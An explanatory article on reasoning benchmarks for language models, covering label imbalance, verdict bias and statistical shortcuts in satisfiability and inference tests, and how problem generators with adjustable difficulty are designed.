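# Benchmarks with controllable difficulty for telling reasoning from the use of label statistics in language models

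## How can a model score well on a reasoning test without reasoning?

A reasoning benchmark is a set of problems with known answers, used to measure how well a language model draws conclusions from stated facts. Many benchmarks ask questions with two possible answers, such as whether a conclusion follows (yes or no), so that a program can grade them. The correct answer to a question is its label. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the label, and it is natural to read high accuracy as a sign that the model can reason.

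When a question has only two possible answers, a model can easily get it right without reasoning. One answer may be correct more often than the other across the test, or a visible property of the questions, such as their length, may correlate with one answer. Researchers have documented such weaknesses since at least the 2010s. Some now generate their test problems by program, which lets them control how hard each problem is and which answer is correct.

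### A formula small enough to check by hand

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Boolean satisfiability, a problem in logic about variables that are each either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as *a* or *not a*. A clause is a set of literals of which at least one must be true. A formula is a collection of clauses, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true at once. If no assignment does, the formula is unsatisfiable. Take this one, with three variables and four clauses:

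(not a or b), (not b or not a), (a or c), (not c or a)

If *a* is true, then *not a* is false, so the first clause can hold only if *b* is true, and the second only if *b* is false. Both can't hold, so *a* must be false. But then the third clause can hold only if *c* is true, and the fourth only if *c* is false, which is also impossible. Since neither value of *a* works, the formula is unsatisfiable.

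The contradiction depends on all four clauses, since deleting any one makes the formula satisfiable. It is easier to see if you read each clause as an "if" statement, because *not a or b* means the same as "if *a*, then *b*". The first two clauses then lead from *a* through *b* to *not a*, and the last two lead from *not a* through *c* back to *a*. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) builds a family of unsatisfiable formulas of any length by lengthening these two chains, and the four-clause formula is one of the smallest in that family.

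For much larger formulas, benchmark designers use an oracle, an exact solver that supplies the correct label. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) used the solver MiniSat for every formula. Such solvers work much like the hand argument. The program guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values the guess forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of values that caused it and backtracks. On the four-clause formula, it might guess that *a* is true, fail at *b*, conclude that *a* must be false, fail at *c*, and stop because there are no other values to try.

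A satisfiable formula also has a witness, which is an assignment that shows it is satisfiable and that a program can check. Without its last clause, the example has the witness "*a* false, *b* false, *c* true", which a program can check in one pass through the clauses. An unsatisfiable formula has no witness, so a model that answers "unsatisfiable" can give only the verdict (the bare answer) or some kind of proof.

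Machine-checkable problems suit this sort of test for fairly practical reasons. The label follows from the logic alone, so there are no annotators to disagree or to leave habits of phrasing in the data, and the problems call for no knowledge of the world. A designer can produce thousands of new problems, change one literal in each, and have the oracle relabel the lot. The witness also gives a second thing to grade. Es-sebbani and colleagues scored verdicts and witnesses separately, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model shows why that is worth doing: on one set of satisfiable ten-clause formulas its verdict was right 100% of the time, but it produced a valid witness only 1.7% of the time. On unsatisfiable formulas of about five clauses, close relatives of the example above, its verdict was never right. The obvious explanation is that it called nearly everything satisfiable. (Other models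 in the same study did far better on those small formulas; Qwen3-Next got all of them.)

### The class prior

When the class prior, the share of items that carry each label, is uneven, a model can score well by always giving the most common label. Suppose 90 of a test's 100 formulas are satisfiable. A program that always prints "satisfiable" scores 90% without reading any of them. A model that worked through every formula and got 15 wrong would score 85% and rank below the program. Overall accuracy hides this problem. Scoring each label separately reveals it, because the program gets 100% of the satisfiable formulas right and 0% of the unsatisfiable ones.

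Labels can be skewed without anyone intending it. In randomly generated formulas, the share that is satisfiable depends heavily on the clause density α, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. Almost every formula is satisfiable when α is low, and almost none is when α is high. Zhang, Chen and Chen generated 320 random formulas at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5, all with 75 variables and three literals per clause, and tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 on them. At a density of 3.5, most of the models had high accuracy, many of them at or near 100%. At 5.0 and above, accuracy for most fell towards zero, because most of these models kept answering "satisfiable" even though the labels had changed. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o1 were the clear exceptions at these higher densities.

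Verdict bias is a tendency to give the same verdict whatever the problem. It differs slightly from exploiting the class prior, because the model need not have any information about the label mix. The bias raises the score when the favored verdict is the more common label and lowers it otherwise. Llama3-70B, a model from 2024, is an extreme case. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that the model wrongly answered "satisfiable" on 80% of formulas that a solver had certified as unsatisfiable, and was right on only 16%.

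The direction of the bias varies from model to model, and newer models have it too. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models 14,320 generated yes/no questions about inferences with words like "probably" and "must". (If Savir is probably going to be at the party, is it true that he might be?) Most models leaned towards one answer regardless of the logic, some strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where yes was correct and questions where no was correct, then scored the model by the lower of the two. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above chance.

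### Statistical features and shortcuts

If the labels are split evenly, always giving the same answer scores 50%. A model may still do better by using a statistical feature, which is any easily computed property of an item that correlates with its label.

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) use problems in which a model must decide whether a statement can be proved from a list of facts and if-then rules. Adding a rule can complete a proof but never undo one, so the statement tends to be provable more often in problems with more rules. In one of their generated datasets, it was provable in about half of the problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. A model that only counted the rules would do fairly well, at least on the longer problems.

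They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on problems from this dataset. It scored 95.5% on new problems that were produced the same way and needed six steps of reasoning. It scored only 57.3% on six-step problems from a second sampling method, which could produce the same range of problems but in different proportions. BERT had enough capacity to do better, because the researchers had also constructed, by hand, parameter settings that solve every problem in the range. Both datasets used the same rules of logic but differed in how features like the number of rules lined up with the labels. The researchers concluded that BERT had learned those features instead of learning to reason.

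This is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder testing conditions. For logic tests, the term can more specifically mean using the class prior or statistical features to answer instead of solving the problem.

### The hypothesis-only baselines of 2018

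The best-known demonstration that a reasoning dataset contained shortcuts is older and used sentences written by people. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). Crowd workers built the Stanford dataset SNLI by writing one hypothesis of each type for each premise they were shown. The three labels are therefore nearly equally common, and always choosing the most common one scores just 34.3%.

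In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. The classifier, fastText, treats a sentence as a bag of words and two-word phrases. It scored 67.0%, compared with the roughly 34% expected if the hypotheses gave no clues to the labels. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

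The clues came from the workers' habits. Negating something is a quick way to contradict a premise, so words like "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction. Workers could quickly write an entailed hypothesis by making the premise vaguer, such as by replacing "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses often added a purpose or a cause, which made them longer. Gururangan and colleagues then tested three strong systems that read the premises as well, scoring them separately on the items the hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard). The best of the three on SNLI scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its overall score of 86.5% therefore overstated its ability, though I would not take this as proof that it ignored the premises, since 72.7% is about twice what guessing would give.

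Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets with a neural sentence encoder. The encoder scored 69.0% on SNLI. It beat always guessing the most common label on six datasets, and on one of those it also beat the best published result from systems that saw the whole input. On the other four, it did no better than guessing the most common label. They argue that inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a dataset that a system can largely answer from one of them is at least partly measuring something else.

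*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the inference data. The same problem occurs in tests that use images. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026), six models that accept images scored 67–95% on 500 questions about parts and wholes when given the picture, and 66–95% when given a plain grey image instead.

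A model that answers correctly without seeing the whole item may still be reasoning, and this possibility matters more as models improve. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. All of them beat random guessing, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. In the reasoning that some models wrote out, Balepur and colleagues found a few superficial cues (picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number) but more often legitimate strategies, such as recalling facts about the options or working out what the missing question must have been. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, its reconstruction matched the original in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it got wrong. Balepur and colleagues accept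 that written reasoning is only weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Still, success on partial input shows that an item can be answered without the rest of it, not that the model lacks the skill the test was meant to measure.

### "Reasoning" as a claim about behaviour

One alternative to judging reasoning by accuracy on a test is to require correct answers across a whole family of problems governed by the same rule, regardless of how the model reaches them. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) explicitly defines reasoning this way. A generator, a program that turns parameter settings and a random seed into a new problem, produces members of the family at any size, and an exact oracle supplies the labels. The model must answer correctly throughout the family, including when the same problem is reworded.

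The family has to include cases where shortcuts give the wrong answer, or a model that uses shortcuts could meet the definition. Always answering "satisfiable" fails on any unsatisfiable formula. To make rule-counting fail, a designer needs long problems whose statement is not provable and short problems whose statement is provable. Designers can produce such cases systematically with matched pairs, which are two problems that differ by a minimal edit and have opposite labels.

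It is surprisingly easy to leave a shortcut in a reasoning test, and Jiang and Zhai's own test problems contain one. Each problem gives statements about a line of people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", followed by a question about the two people at the ends. GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of these correctly with 1,024 people in the line, but when each problem also came in an equivalent rewording, it got both versions right only 56.8% of the time, so it fails the condition. Even a model that passed might not have followed the chain from one end to the other, as Jiang and Zhai point out. If Amy is at one end and in front of anybody, she must be at the front, so a single statement is enough to answer the question.

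The behavioural claim is modest and easy to confuse with claims about what happens inside the model. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, surveys definitions of reasoning and finds that they mostly describe a process, roughly thinking about something logically and systematically. He argues that language models do not fit these definitions, because they map text to probabilities for what comes next and are trained to match regularities in the data, and nothing in that training enforces logical consistency. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that when models write out intermediate steps and use them to refine their answers, this should count as a subset of human reasoning. The two sides could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether models reason, because outward performance does not determine the internal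 rules and states behind it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) traces this point to Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance.

The same gap makes failures ambiguous. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of understanding other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the wording of the question. A model that cannot produce the required answer format may be in a similar position. It has failed that version of the task under the behavioural definition, but the failure does not show which part of the task it could not do.

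A middle position is that the method matters even if the inner mechanism does not. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) treats a correct answer to a science problem as suspect if the solution reached it by search, enumeration or guessing instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. I think search and enumeration are less of a worry for satisfiability. A model that tried all eight assignments of the four-clause formula and reported that none worked would have solved it by a method that is correct for every formula. The method becomes impractical for larger formulas, since 50 variables have more than a quadrillion possible assignments.

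## How are problem families with adjustable difficulty built?

Generators cover very different subjects, but most build a family of problems by roughly the same recipe:

1. Choose the parameters, such as the number of variables or the number of inferences the answer depends on.
2. Draw a latent problem from a random seed. "Latent" means that the problem is still a formal object, such as a list of clauses, with no wording yet. The same parameters and seed always give the same problem.
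3. Compute the label with an oracle.
4. Check that the problem has the intended structure, and discard it if not.
5. Render the problem as text.

### Drawing the problem and labelling it

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows this order fairly closely. Its generator covers 39 types of combinatorial problem, such as colouring a graph or scheduling groups of golfers. For each type, it samples parameters from a set range, encodes the problem for a solver, solves it, fills in a prompt and saves everything in one record, including the solving time. Designers who work this way accept whatever mix of labels the parameter ranges produce. In the main MathConstraint set, 69.3% of the problems are satisfiable.

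The alternative is to pick the label first and build a problem that must have it. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger et al., 2026) does this for most of its tasks, which concern Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram of places that hold tokens and transitions that use up tokens in some places and produce them in others. One task asks whether a net can deadlock, meaning reach a state where no transition can happen. The generator models several processes that each need two shared resources and pick them up one at a time. For a net that can deadlock, it arranges the resources in a ring, so that every process can end up holding one resource while waiting for its neighbour's. For a net that can't, it ranks the resources and makes each process take the lower-ranked one first, which rules out a ring of waiting processes. The two kinds of net are similar in size. Koussios and colleagues then checked every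 label independently, mostly to catch mistakes in the construction.

Choosing the label in advance lets a designer set the label mix exactly and avoids generating problems only to throw them away. But each construction may leave its own traces in the finished problem. To look for these, Koussios and colleagues fitted linear models to simple totals, such as the numbers of places, arcs and tokens. These models did not beat the trivial baseline by more than 4 percentage points on any of the six tasks. A test like this could miss subtler clues, but it would probably have caught one as plain as the number of rules in the BERT experiment.

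### Checking the structure and writing the text

The structural check is easy to overlook. A generator can build a long chain of statements and still leave a shortcut to the answer. In Jiang and Zhai's problems about lines of people, one statement was enough however many people stood in the line, so the nominal depth had little to do with the work required.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) builds its generator around this check. It tests defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion that earlier information supported. In one of its twelve tasks, a model must say whether each of several claims is justified, overruled or undecided. A random set of rules might leave every claim justified, with no conflict to reason about, so the generator keeps a problem only if all three statuses occur among the claims in question. It tries seeds until it has enough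 acceptable problems, and records how many it rejected.

Rendering a formula as text can make a correct label wrong. In their benchmark of formulas with at most two literals per clause, Es-sebbani and colleagues use six fixed templates, which turn a formula into plain logic or into a puzzle about letters, teams, party guests, lit rooms or doors. All but the team template end each clause with "(or both)", so a reader could take "Either Ann is on the Red team or Bob is on the Blue team" to exclude both. That reading makes every clause stricter and could turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. The effect was probably small, since the models scored similarly on all six templates.

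Free wording needs more checking. Es-sebbani and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each clause as a short passage of a detective, spy or heist story. A language model then extracted the two literals from the passage, and a program compared them with the original clause. About 95% of the clauses passed on the first attempt. The program used a fixed sentence for the 3.3% that failed three times.

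### The usual difficulty parameters

Most generators offer some selection from a short list of parameters:

| Parameter | What changes in the problem | Demand it should raise |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of variables, clauses or objects | Reading the problem and keeping track of its parts |
| Depth | Number of inferences between the given facts and the answer | Carrying a chain of inferences through without a slip |
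| Distractors | Material that cannot affect the label | Finding the part of the problem that matters |
| Number of solutions | How many assignments satisfy the formula | Searching for a witness, usually harder when there are few |
| Coupling | How far a choice in one part restricts choices elsewhere | Carrying consequences across, and revising earlier choices |

The right-hand column lists the intended effect of each parameter, but changing a parameter often raises other demands as well. Size is the easiest setting to change and perhaps the hardest to interpret, because a bigger problem usually has both more text and more inferences. *SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) graded generated problems from 0 to 1 by factors such as rule-chain length, distractors and graph size. The harder graph problems also had longer text, and the length alone distorted measurements taken inside the model.

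The remedy is to give each parameter its own control and vary one at a time. *QMFOL* (2026), a generator of problems in a restricted form of first-order logic, has separate settings for depth, width and distractor rules. *CombEval* (2026), which generates counting problems, has them for the number of entities, the number of constraints and the depth of reasoning. In its experiments, the running time of an exact solver depended heavily on the number of entities and constraints and only moderately on depth. *CombEval* suggests, though, that depth may affect a language model more, because the model has to carry out the steps itself.

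Some difficulty parameters don't apply to every task. In one PetriBench task, the model must count the different states a net can reach within a few steps. Any added transition that can happen may change the count, so only transitions that can never happen could serve as distractors. Koussios and colleagues decided against adding these because they would mostly have made the text longer.

### The implication graph

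The benchmark by Es-sebbani and colleagues is a more detailed example of how a designer can control structure. It uses 2-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause has at most two literals, as in the four-clause formula from the previous section. Each clause can be read as an "if" statement, so a graph can represent the whole formula.

This implication graph has one node for every literal, so each variable has two nodes. If either literal in a clause *(p or q)* is false, the other must be true, so the clause adds two arrows, one from *not p* to *q* and one from *not q* to *p*. For instance, the clause *(not a or b)* adds arrows from *a* to *b* and from *not b* to *not a*.

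A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable *x*, the arrows lead from *x* to *not x* and back. Together, these two paths rule out both values of *x*, as they did for *a* in the four-clause formula. If no variable has both paths, a solver can build a witness by picking an undecided literal that doesn't lead to its own negation, making it and everything it leads to true, and repeating until every variable has a value.

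The test is quick even for very large formulas, but it is useful to a benchmark designer mainly because it shows why each formula has its label. An unsatisfiable formula contains a particular loop of arrows, and the designer can choose the loop's length, how it divides into two paths, and how much else surrounds it.

### Four families of formulas

To produce unsatisfiable formulas, the generator builds such a loop directly. It picks *L* different variables and takes one literal from each, *x1* to *xL*. It then lays out two chains, with a number *k* that sets where the first one ends:

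x1 → x2 → … → xk → not x1

not x1 → x(k+1) → … → xL → x1

Each arrow becomes one clause. The first chain has *k* arrows and the second has *L* − *k* + 1, so the formula has *L* + 1 clauses. If *L* = 3, *k* = 2 and the literals are *a*, *b* and *c*, the chains are *a* → *b* → *not a* and *not a* → *c* → *a*. Their clauses are (not a or b), (not b or not a), (a or c) and (not c or a), the same as in the earlier four-clause example.

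As in that example, every clause is essential, so a sound argument that a 100-clause cycle is unsatisfiable has to use all 100 clauses. The split *k* changes only how they divide between the two chains. At *k* = 1, the first chain is the single clause *(not x1 or not x1)*, which states that *x1* is false, and the other 99 clauses are in the second chain.

The other three generators produce satisfiable formulas.

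**Free variables.** The generator chooses *f* of the *n* variables to be free. It uses two clauses to set each remaining variable equal to one of the free variables or to its negation, so the formula has 2(*n* − *f*) clauses. If *p* is free, for example, the clauses *(not q or not p)* and *(p or q)* make *q* the opposite of *p*. The values of the free variables determine all the others, so the formula has exactly 2^*f* solutions.

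**Planted backbones.** A backbone is a set of variables that have the same values in every solution. To force *x* to be true, the generator adds an extra variable *e* and the clauses *(x or e)* and *(x or not e)*. Whatever value *e* takes, one of these clauses requires *x* to be true. The rest of the formula uses other variables, and its literals are either all positive or all negated, so setting those variables all to true or all to false, respectively, satisfies it.

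In the **bridges** family, one region of the formula contains only positive clauses such as *(p or p′)*, and another, with different variables, contains only negative clauses such as *(not q or not q′)*. Setting every variable in the positive region to true and every variable in the negative region to false satisfies both. The generator then adds one bridge clause, *(not p or q)*, which this assignment violates. Changing only *q* to true satisfies the bridge, and each negative clause containing *q* is still satisfied by its other literal. To find this repair, a solver has to notice the bridge and reverse a choice that looked safe.

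### Which parameters moved accuracy

Es-sebbani and colleagues first set every structural parameter to its middle value and varied only the number of clauses. They tested seven open-weight models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. Each setting had ten formulas, each in six wordings, for a total of 60 prompts.

Accuracy on unsatisfiable cycles fell sharply as the formulas grew from about five clauses to about 100. Qwen3-Next fell from 100% to 76.7%, OLMo-3 from 98.3% to 51.7%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 91.7% to 40.0%. Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell to zero.

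Some of this decline had little to do with logic, because the researchers counted unfinished and unreadable answers as wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus often ran past its output limit. Averaged over all sizes, it failed on about 68% of the cycles but called only 20% of them satisfiable, so most of its failures were missing answers. A higher output limit might have changed its results.

The researchers then held the number of clauses fixed and moved one structural parameter at a time through seven values, concentrating in these follow-up experiments on four of the models. The free-variable formulas had 20 clauses and the others 75. The table gives p-values from these sweeps and from coarser ones pooled across several sizes. A p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the parameter had no effect, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant. (The paper's running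 text quotes a few of them differently from its own table of tests. The figures here follow the table of tests.)

| Family | Parameter | Effect on performance | p, seven values at one size | p, pooled over sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Split between the two chains | Even splits harder, at 75 clauses | 0.007 | 0.81 |
| Free variables | Ratio of free to bound variables | More free variables, harder | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
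| Backbone | Share of variables in the backbone | About 10% lower from none to all | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| Backbone | Density of the one-sided clauses | Denser somewhat easier | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Backbone | Positive or negative one-sided clauses | None found | 0.94 | not reported |
| Bridge | Share of positive clauses | Even shares harder | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Bridge | Variables relative to clauses | Worst at middle values | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
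| Bridge | Position of the bridge in the list | None found | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The ratio of free to bound variables had the most striking effect. The models did worse at higher ratios, even though formulas with 20 clauses have ten bound variables, so a higher ratio means more free variables and more solutions. Es-sebbani and colleagues explain that the models tended to merge variables that must be equal or opposite, and a few large groups simplify a formula faster than many small ones. Coupling between variables therefore seems to have helped the models here, although it would be expected to make a problem harder.

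The researchers initially predicted that very uneven cycle splits would be hardest, because one chain is then long. At 75 clauses, however, even splits were harder. The researchers now suggest that the short chain in an uneven split makes it easier for a model to start finding the contradiction. No other size showed a significant effect, so the evidence for either explanation is weak.

The bridge's position had no detectable effect, apparently because many models restated the clauses as an unordered set before they started. One would expect a late bridge to cause trouble for a solver that reads from top to bottom. However, each setting had only ten formulas, so these tests could easily miss a modest effect.

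One weakness of the design is that a formula's family gives away its label. Every cycle formula is unsatisfiable, and every formula from the other three generators is satisfiable. The families aren't hard to recognise, because free-variable formulas consist of pairs of clauses over the same two variables, backbones contain such pairs too, and all but one of the clauses in a bridge formula have two literals of the same sign. Long cycles usually show neither pattern. The tested models had no obvious way to learn which family went with which label, but a model trained on this benchmark could learn this. Verdict bias is a more immediate concern, since a tendency to answer "satisfiable" lowers a model's score on cycles and raises it on the other three families.

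### What filler clauses do

Distractors in this benchmark are filler clauses that use new variables and can be satisfied independently of the other clauses. Es-sebbani and colleagues compared formulas of 75 core clauses plus 25 filler clauses with formulas of 75 core clauses alone and of 100 core clauses. The first comparison shows how much adding filler hurts performance, and the second shows whether filler hurts as much as the same number of additional core clauses. For the free-variable family, they compared 20 core clauses plus 30 filler clauses with 20 core clauses alone and with 50 core clauses.

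When the core stayed the same, filler significantly lowered performance in all three satisfiable families but made no significant difference in the cycle family. One possible reason is that the researchers' scoring required a witness for satisfiable formulas. The witness has to satisfy the filler clauses too, so filler adds work even though it can't change the label. On a cycle, a model can ignore the filler once it has found the contradiction.

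The families also differ when formulas of equal length are compared. Free-variable formulas were easier with 20 core clauses and 30 filler clauses than with 50 core clauses, which suggests that the models had trouble with the structure and not just the amount of text. The written reasoning supports this, because models that failed to merge equal variables kept rechecking them against each other. In the backbone and bridge families, filler resembles the one-sided regions already there and may have worked mainly by hiding the overall pattern. Few of these differences were significant at the middle difficulty setting alone, but they emerged when the researchers combined three settings.

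### One difficulty number, or several

A family with eight adjustable parameters is useful for diagnosis but awkward when a designer wants harder problems in dozens of tasks at once. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) controls difficulty with a single number. Its 28 task families, which include planning, logic, grammar and equations, are mainly meant to supply training data. Each generator translates the number into its own settings, such as proof depth, number of variables or plan length. The number can take any value, so the generator rounds at random where a setting must be whole. A setting of 3.4 variables, for example, gives three variables 60% of the time and four the rest.

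An earlier paper on the suite, also called *Reasoning Core* (2025), says that the generators control both the minimum and maximum depth of a problem. Without a minimum, a high setting would still produce many shallow problems. The 2026 version also limits how often any one answer may appear in a batch, so that a common label doesn't make up most of it.

Lacombe and colleagues tested the difficulty setting on GPT-5, with 200 problems per task at level 0 and 200 at level 5. The setting "works as intended for most tasks", with GPT-5 failing more often at level 5. In the other tasks, level 5 was not clearly harder. Even where it was, the test doesn't identify the cause, because raising the level may have changed several things about the problems at once. Levels also aren't directly comparable across tasks, because nothing in the design makes level 5 in planning as hard as level 5 in arithmetic.

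ArgGYM has 15 numbered configurations that vary features such as derivation depth, branching, attacking and defending arguments, and distractors. Deveci and colleagues describe the configurations as "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty", and warn that a higher number doesn't guarantee a harder problem.

On average, scores fell as the configuration number rose. Between the first five configurations and the last five, the share of tasks completed without error dropped from 88.1% to 76.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 57.5% to 35.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and from 45.2% to 16.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. But when Deveci and colleagues controlled statistically for the structure of each problem, the configuration number had no detectable further effect in 11 of the 12 tasks, so it is mostly a label for a set of structural features. They could identify some of the features that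 mattered in the task about the status of claims, where models made more mistakes on undecided claims and on claims with longer derivations. The number of claims in the question made no clear difference.

Pati and colleagues built a harder version of MathConstraint by running their generator with more demanding parameter ranges and keeping only problems that at least one frontier model had failed. The accuracy of frontier models without tools fell from 72.6–87.6% on the original set to 18.5–66.9% on the harder one. This drop reflects both the new parameters and the selection of problems that models get wrong, and the published scores don't separate the two effects.

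PetriBench has two main difficulty controls for most tasks. One sets how much structure determines the answer, and the other sets how much distracting structure surrounds it. Koussios and colleagues held the remaining parameters fixed because changing them didn't reliably make problems harder. For instance, extra tokens at the start may not make a problem harder if the dependencies between transitions stay the same. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort scored 96.4% on the easy set, 90.9% on the medium set and 77.8% on the hard set, while random guessing would score about 25%.

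They also varied the two controls together for two models at medium effort, with 50 problems per combination. Both models generally did worse as the problems became more complex, but the controls affected them differently. On the deadlock task, additional distractors hurt Gemini 3.8 Flash far more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a task that asks for the smallest number of steps needed to put enough tokens in a given place, Gemini coped well with distractors and struggled mainly with depth, in sharp contrast to GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether a deep problem is harder than one with many distractors could therefore depend on the model.

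## Does an even split of labels remove the shortcuts?

On a test with evenly split labels, a model that always answers "satisfiable" scores only 50%. But an even split is hard to maintain while adjusting difficulty, because in some problem families the same setting controls both the difficulty and the split. Even when the split is exact, statistical features of the problems can still predict the labels.

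### Density changes difficulty and labels together

The standard example is random 3-SAT, in which every clause has three literals. The generator fixes the number of variables, *N*, and draws *L* clauses independently. For each clause, it picks three different variables and negates each one with probability 1/2. The clause density α is *L*/*N*.

A short calculation shows why the label depends on the density. An assignment violates a random clause only if it makes all three literals false, which has a probability of 1/8. It therefore satisfies all *L* clauses with probability (7/8)^*L*. Since there are 2^*N* assignments, the average number of solutions per formula is

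2^*N* × (7/8)^*L* = (2 × (7/8)^α)^*N*

With 75 variables, this average is more than 20 million at a density of 3.5 and less than 0.05 at a density of 5.5. So at most one formula in 20 can have a solution at the higher density.

The average number of solutions doesn't drop to 1 until the density reaches about 5.19, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull it up. Most large formulas become unsatisfiable well before that. Around a density of 4.26, formulas go from nearly all satisfiable to nearly none, and the fall gets steeper as *N* grows. This density is called the satisfiability threshold, and the sudden change is a phase transition. *Super Strong ETH is False for Random k-SAT* (2018) cites a proof by Ding, Sly and Sun that a sharp threshold exists for clauses of *k* literals when *k* is large enough. The figure of 4.26 for three literals comes from experiments and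 calculations.

Conventional solvers also have to work hardest near the threshold. Well below it, a formula has so many solutions that a solver soon finds one, and well above it, there are so many constraints that a solver soon runs into a contradiction. The same problems may not be hard for language models. A designer who raises the density to make problems harder also changes the label mix, so if accuracy then falls, verdict bias alone could be the reason.

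Verdict bias explains much of the fall in accuracy that Zhang, Chen and Chen found with their 75-variable formulas, since most of their models kept answering "satisfiable" as the density rose. At a density of 3.5, OpenAI's o1 was less accurate than most of the others, apparently because it answered "unsatisfiable" more often. A test of only low-density formulas would have ranked it below models that hardly ever answered "unsatisfiable". Only GPT-5's share of "satisfiable" answers roughly followed the solver's curve, although it fell later and much more gradually.

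More elaborate scores didn't solve the problem. One such score, recall, is the share of items with a given label that a model identifies correctly, so it is undefined when no items have that label. This happened for unsatisfiable formulas at a density of 3.5, where all the formulas were satisfiable, and for satisfiable formulas at the highest densities, where none were. The researchers also asked each model how many times it had branched and backtracked. A solver's branch count peaks near the threshold, but the models' reported counts mostly stayed low or varied without a clear pattern.

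### Unsatisfiable formulas at low density

In a second experiment, Zhang, Chen and Chen made density a misleading cue. They generated formulas at densities from 3.5 to 4.0, where most large formulas are satisfiable, and kept only the unsatisfiable ones. They collected 70 formulas at each of 13 sizes, from 5 to 140 variables, but stopped testing some models before the largest size once the trend was clear.

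Accuracy declined as the formulas grew, and it dropped sharply from 25 variables onwards. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than the general-purpose models but also got worse on larger formulas. Older general-purpose models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed almost completely on the larger formulas.

This experiment shows that many of the high scores at low density came from the label mix. It can't measure reasoning by itself, because every formula is unsatisfiable and a program that always prints "unsatisfiable" would score 100%. Unsatisfiable formulas at low density also become rarer as the formulas grow, because the threshold sharpens. Those that remain may be unsatisfiable because a small group of clauses happens to conflict, so the 140-variable formulas in this set may not be typical of 140-variable formulas in general.

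### Predicting satisfiability at the threshold

One remedy is to generate every formula at the threshold. About half will be satisfiable, and all formulas with the same number of variables can have the same number of clauses, so neither the class prior nor the density helps a model guess the label.

In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) found that some features of a formula still predict whether it is satisfiable, even when about half of the formulas are. They generated 1,000 formulas at each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables in steps of 25. In most sets, between 49% and 51% of the formulas were satisfiable. At the largest size, a good solver took a median of ten hours per formula.

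For each formula, the researchers computed 61 features that are cheap compared with solving it:

- 7 describe its size.
- 29 describe graphs of how its variables and clauses are connected.
- 13 measure the balance between positive and negated literals.
- 6 measure how close it is to a Horn formula, an easy type in which each clause has at most one positive literal.
- 6 come from a linear program, explained below.

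They left out features that involve running a solver for a short time, because such a run sometimes finds the answer.

They then trained a decision forest, a collection of 99 decision trees that vote on the label. It learned from 60% of the formulas of a given size and predicted the labels of the other 40%. Its median accuracy over 25 random divisions of the data ranged from 68.2% to 76.2%, depending on the size, and showed no sign of falling as the formulas grew.

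Two features contributed most to predicting the labels. The first comes from a relaxed version of the problem in which each variable can take any value between 0 and 1, so that if *a* is 0.3, *not a* is 0.7. The literals in each clause must add up to at least 1, and a linear program finds values that make the total over all clauses as large as possible. The feature is the standard deviation of the variables' distances from the nearest whole number, divided by the mean of those distances.

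The second feature, sign imbalance, can be computed by counting alone. For each variable, it measures how far the share of positive occurrences is from one half. Twice the average of these distances is 0 if every variable appears equally often with and without negation, and 1 if every variable appears with only one sign.

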